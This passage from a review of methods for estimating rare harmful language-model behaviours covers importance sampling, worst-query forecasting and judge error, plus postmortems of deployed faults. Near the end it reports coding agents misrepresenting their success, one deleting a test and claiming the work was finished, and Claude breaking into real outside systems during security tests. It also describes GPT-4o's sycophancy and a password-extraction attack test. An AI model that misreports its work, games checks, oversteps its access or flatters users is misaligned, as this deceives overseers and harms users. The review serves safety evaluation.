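Here hᵢ is 1 if the judge finds answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the answer's probability under the model being tested, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal. The researcher can calculate both probabilities exactly from the two models. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the tested model gets a weight of 1/1,000.

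Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01%, and the proposal gives the same answer with probability 10%. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. A sample of 1,000 from the proposal will contain about 100, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true 0.01%. Its typical error is about a tenth of the estimate, and sampling directly from the original would take over a million answers to be as accurate.

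The reduction in samples is smaller in practice because a model has many possible harmful answers, and the proposal doesn't make them all more likely by the same factor. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling would, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and the reduction was larger for rarer behaviors.

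Using a more harmful proposal can worsen the estimate. If the proposal differs too much from the model being tested, a few answers dominate the estimate, as Yang and colleagues found. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the model being tested. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to the rate of harmful answers, but building this proposal requires already knowing which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues instead compared a range of proposals on a tenth of the queries and chose the one closest to the ideal.

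The method can fail badly if the proposal almost never produces one kind of failure. Suppose the original model in the example also gives a second kind of harmful answer, with probability 0.03%, so that its true rate is 0.04%. If the proposal gives this second kind only once in a million samples, 1,000 samples have a 99.9% chance of containing none, and the estimate will be about 0.01%, a quarter of the true rate. If one does appear, its weight is 300 and the estimate jumps to 30%. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 0.04% over many repetitions, but almost all of them are too low, and repeating the test will usually give about the same wrong figure.

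One safeguard is to sample some of the answers from the model being tested. If half come from that model and half from the proposal, and the researcher calculates the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed 2. Finding a kind of failure that the proposal misses then can't cause a huge jump in the estimate, although finding it still takes about as many answers as direct sampling would.

Very low estimates are hard to check. Using 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one request about five times in a trillion. That rate is too low to confirm by direct sampling, and their accuracy test excluded queries for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answers.

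Importance sampling could also reduce the work of comparing an original model with an altered one. A researcher could judge one set of answers sampled from a proposal distribution, then weight them twice, once using the original model's probabilities and once using the altered model's. Because both estimates would use the same answers, some of the sampling error would cancel out of the difference. The proposal distribution would have to cover both models' failures, including any that the alteration introduced.

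### Rare inputs

Importance sampling on a single query estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to that query. Earlier work studied rare queries instead, using models that always give the same answer to the same input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured how often small models output a particular token when given random text, including random English words and fragments of code. They ran each model on over four billion inputs and found tokens that it output between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. They then tested whether other methods could estimate these rates from only 65,536 runs.

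Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that triggered the token, gave the most accurate estimates. The best alternative used the model's final activations. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into over four billion artificial ones. The estimated rate was the share of artificial activations that would produce the token. This method works only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee.

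Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use activations, because importance sampling fails if no one can find an input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. It would be just as hard to find inputs that reveal the undetectable planted differences that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

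In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They adapted another method, splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. It finds the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates more like them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats the process. If one in ten activations passes at each of four stages, the event's probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

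Splitting was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the method that recombines activations was often better, because it tends to overestimate. An estimate that is biased upward may therefore be preferable for safety tests, where an underestimate can lead to releasing a dangerous model.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to whole answers without access to the models' activations. The researchers estimated how often artificial prompts led 12 models to write extremely long answers, and also tested 10 of the models for repetitive ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 answers. The probabilities varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, so the researchers describe each one as a property of the model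 and the prompts together, and warn against reading it as a rate in actual use.

### Forecasting the worst query

A test may have 1,000 queries while users send millions, and some of those queries will be riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst will be. Their method relies on elicitation probabilities, which differ between queries even when none has yet produced a harmful answer. It has five steps:

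1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each calculate the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

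The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the worst query by about the same factor.

In the example below, that factor is 1.5 for the original model and 2 for the altered one. The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

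| Number of queries | Worst elicitation probability, original model | Worst elicitation probability, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 10% |

The altered model looks safer in a test of 100 queries and equally safe in a test of 1,000, but its worst query among 100,000 is about six times as risky. A researcher who compared only the worst query in either test would miss this increase in risk.

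Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, p was the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which takes only a single run of the model to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were off by at most one power of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

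They also ran a smaller test with sampled answers, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Sampling enough answers for this takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling for the first step of the forecast.

Besides the risk from the worst query, small risks can add up across many queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

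A forecast can fail if the sample it is based on lacks a rare kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built a test in which a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the queries were especially effective attacks. A sample of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while one of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the smaller sample usually reflects only the ordinary queries, so its forecast for the larger sample is much too low.

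The same method also gave forecasts that were too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They propose training models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error in the password test about 60-fold. This training may be useful to a developer, but it changes the model, so it can't show how an existing altered model behaves.

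### Judges' mistakes

Researchers can't read millions of answers, so they usually have another model judge them. When a behavior is rare, nearly all the answers are harmless, so even a very accurate judge can flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. If the judge also finds 90% of the harmful ones, then in 100,000 answers it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 100.

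A standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f),

where f is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags and r is the share of harmful answers that it finds. In the example, the flagged rate is 0.19%, so the corrected rate is (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%.

The correction requires accurate values of f and r. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from answers that people have labeled, but f can be as hard to measure as the behavior itself. If people label 1,000 harmless answers, the judge will wrongly flag one on average, but it could easily flag none or two. The corrected rate would be 0.21% if it flagged none and slightly below zero if it flagged two. It is more practical for people to check every flagged answer, since there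 are few.

Checking flagged answers doesn't find the harmful ones that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-service-style agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people identified, and it flagged no failures in one set of conversations. If a judge finds a fifth of harmful answers, the upper bound on their rate after n answers with no flags is about 15/n instead of 3/n. If no one knows what share the judge finds, zero flags give no upper bound.

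Comparing two models on the same prompts helps with some of these problems. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' answers, the false alarms cancel out when you subtract one flagged rate from the other, but they still make a relative change look smaller. If the altered model doubled the true rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged rate would rise by only about half, from 0.19% to 0.28%.

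The judge may also be less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Abbas and colleagues showed that a curly apostrophe can hide refusals from an automatic detector. If altering a model changes the style of its answers, it could therefore also appear to change their safety. Human raters should label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

### Prompts that the test leaves out

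A measured rate applies only to the prompts in the test, and small changes in wording can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28%. That was the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, and a typical one had less effect. But users who send the same request in many ways will sometimes find such a wording.

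Replaying real conversations covers many wordings that a researcher wouldn't think of. It can still miss rare or new ones, and people may use a more capable model differently. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. Outside researchers usually can't see recent conversations, and when the team used an older public collection instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

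Test prompts can closely resemble real ones on average and still miss rare kinds of prompts. Suppose real prompts have the same distribution as the test prompts, except that one in 100,000 is of a kind the test lacks. The KL divergence between the two distributions, weighted by the test prompts, is only 0.00001 nats, but ten million real prompts will include about 100 of the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that, however small the KL divergence between two collections of prompts, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart if the number of prompts is large enough.

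Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability. In principle, this would include triggers no one had thought of, such as a clue that the model is no longer being tested. But any particular trigger would be extremely unlikely, so the method would need to be accurate at rates far below those researchers can now check.

### Models with an explanation substituted in

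The survey of rare-event research by Eshra and colleagues describes no study that applied these methods to a model in which an SAE or a circuit replaced the original component. Angell, Jones, Wu and their co-authors all tested complete models. The closest evidence is from Kaya and others, who compared how often models gave harmful answers to the same prompts before and after compression.

Such a test is possible with SAEs. A researcher with the model's weights can insert the SAE, sample answers, and calculate the probability of any answer with and without it. Sampling 10,000 answers to each of the 313 queries from both models would require about 6.3 million answers. If importance sampling reduced that number by the same factor as it did for Angell and colleagues, about 310,000 to 630,000 would be enough. The researcher should also sample some answers directly from the model with the SAE,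 because a proposal distribution chosen to match the original model's failures could miss new ones that the SAE causes.

An explanation can be incomplete even if the altered model gives fewer harmful answers than the original. If the original complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 times and the altered model never does, the altered model is safer, but the explanation has left out whatever makes the original comply. The circuit for choosing between two names had this problem, as it reproduced only 15% of GPT-2 Small's mistakes.

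## Failures in deployed models that aggregate scores missed

Developers have sometimes released changes that made their models noticeably worse for users, even though overall test scores looked fine. Some of these faults affected too few requests to change an average score much. Others affected a large share of answers, but no test measured the quality that had changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of several cases.

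These accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments on compressed models. The scores that did not reveal the faults were mostly benchmark averages and user ratings, and neither company reports how mean loss or KL divergence changed. The accounts also mostly lack controls, such as sending the same requests to the faulty and repaired systems, so it is hard to tell how much user dissatisfaction each fault caused.

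### Misrouted requests and stray characters

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded some of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run the models for users, not in the models' training.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. From August 5, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic divided requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a test through one service could miss a fault that was affecting users of another.

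Errors in a small share of requests can affect many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual errors were more clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their complaints seemed to contradict one another.

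A fault like this would barely change an average score. If misrouting made a correct answer 10 percentage points less likely, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.08 points, while accuracy on a 1,000-question benchmark typically varies by about a point through chance. Even misrouting 16% of requests would lower accuracy by only 1.6 points. The fault would not affect a benchmark run on a separate test server. Anthropic now plans to test quality continuously on the systems that serve users.

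The second fault, a configuration error introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected, but the fault resembles the earlier example in which ten positions out of 100,000 had a very large divergence. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change, a much more direct check than an average score.

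### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in the step that selects a token after the model has calculated the probabilities. Claude normally samples from a reduced set of tokens, as the models in the Qwen team's study did, but with a higher threshold, such as 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. This removes very unlikely tokens and should always keep the most probable one. Because the models are too large for one chip, the program has to sort probabilities held on many chips. The fault developed as follows:

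1. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chips, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time.
2. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could now disagree. For example, 0.5012 becomes 0.5 in this 16-bit format. If one operation finds a maximum of 0.5012 and another looks for a token with at least that probability, it finds none.
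3. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the program was set to choose it every time. Engineers added a workaround for that setting.
4. In late August 2025, they rewrote the selection code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The program used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which should have made errors only among the least likely ones. For certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

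In the "The door is" example, removing "open" from the original model's choices would raise the probability of "closed" from 30% to 75% and of "locked" from 10% to 25%. Total variation would be 0.6 and the KL divergence would be infinite, but a reader might not notice anything wrong because both remaining words make sense.

An ordinary loss test wouldn't detect this fault either, because it uses the probabilities that the model calculates before the program discards any tokens, and the fault came later. The mean loss could therefore be the same with and without the fault, however many requests it affected. To detect it, a researcher has to test the text that the complete system produces.

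The fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. After users complained, it did the same for Opus 3. It never reproduced the problem in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It now uses an exact method to find the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

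Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then releases them to a small group first. It says its tests failed partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. If a model writes one odd token and still solves the problem, its benchmark score doesn't change, even though the user sees the token. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. It has since developed tests that more reliably tell a working system from a broken one.

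### Flattery that users rated highly

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users and others that validated their doubts, fueled their anger or encouraged impulsive actions.

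The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favored agreeable answers.

The update did well in automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and had not been asked to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the favorable scores against the testers' vague concern and released the update.

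A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured the same thing more precisely. User ratings were also part of both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably score well. Suppose an update raises approval from 70% to 73% in 99% of conversations and encourages something dangerous in the other 1%. Even if every user in that 1% disapproved, overall approval would rise to 72.3%, and the actual figure would probably be higher because some of them would approve.

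OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It doesn't say what share of answers were sycophantic or how many people received them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

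The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some new versions to volunteers first. The sycophancy tests address this particular failure, while the other measures might catch problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

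### A small drop on one test

Anthropic had another series of quality problems in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates in effect | Where it applied | Results of earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 – April 7 | Users who kept the default setting, as most did | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
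| Deletion of Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 – April 20 | Sessions with three recent models | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown a small decline, which the company accepted in exchange for speed, so this wasn't a hidden fault. Users disagreed with that choice.

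The second was a bug that appeared only after a user returned to an idle session. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once at that point, but it kept doing so at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions, and became forgetful and repetitive. A test of short, uninterrupted tasks would never trigger this bug, no matter how many tasks it included. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

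The third change comes closest to a controlled comparison. It was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between actions. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. If nine other tests had shown no change, the average over all ten would have fallen by only 0.3%, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

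Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions. It also plans to release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the same version as the public.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, independently analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to making changes first. The analysis measured behavior directly, but the earlier and later sessions didn't repeat the same tasks, so differences in the work could account for some of the shift. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of the findings.

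### A rare word that became a habit

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* contrasts this habit with faults that lower a test score or disturb a training metric, because it developed gradually and a single goblin metaphor could be charming. The company had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT.

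The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as one in the other styles. The behavior also spread to the other styles during training.

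As with other rare tokens, a change like this would barely affect the average loss. Counting the word would reveal it immediately, but only if someone thought to do so. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI noticed the increase early and apparently wasn't very concerned. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, users complained that the word appeared in almost every conversation, and a second investigation found the cause. OpenAI withdrew the personality that month and removed the faulty reward.

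### Faults that nobody noticed

We know about these cases because someone noticed them. Thai characters, flattery and goblins are easy to notice, but a slightly worse answer to a medical question may never prompt a complaint. The companies also had no reason to report the many changes that scored well and caused no trouble. So the cases show that good scores can accompany serious faults, but not how often this happens.

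Searching old records can reveal some failures that nobody reported, but only if the search covers the right records. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. It missed a fourth because the scan didn't include the transcripts of that incident.

Outside researchers can also look for failures in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions with AI programming agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a software test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had finished converting the set. A benchmark that checks only whether the finished code runs could count that session as a success.
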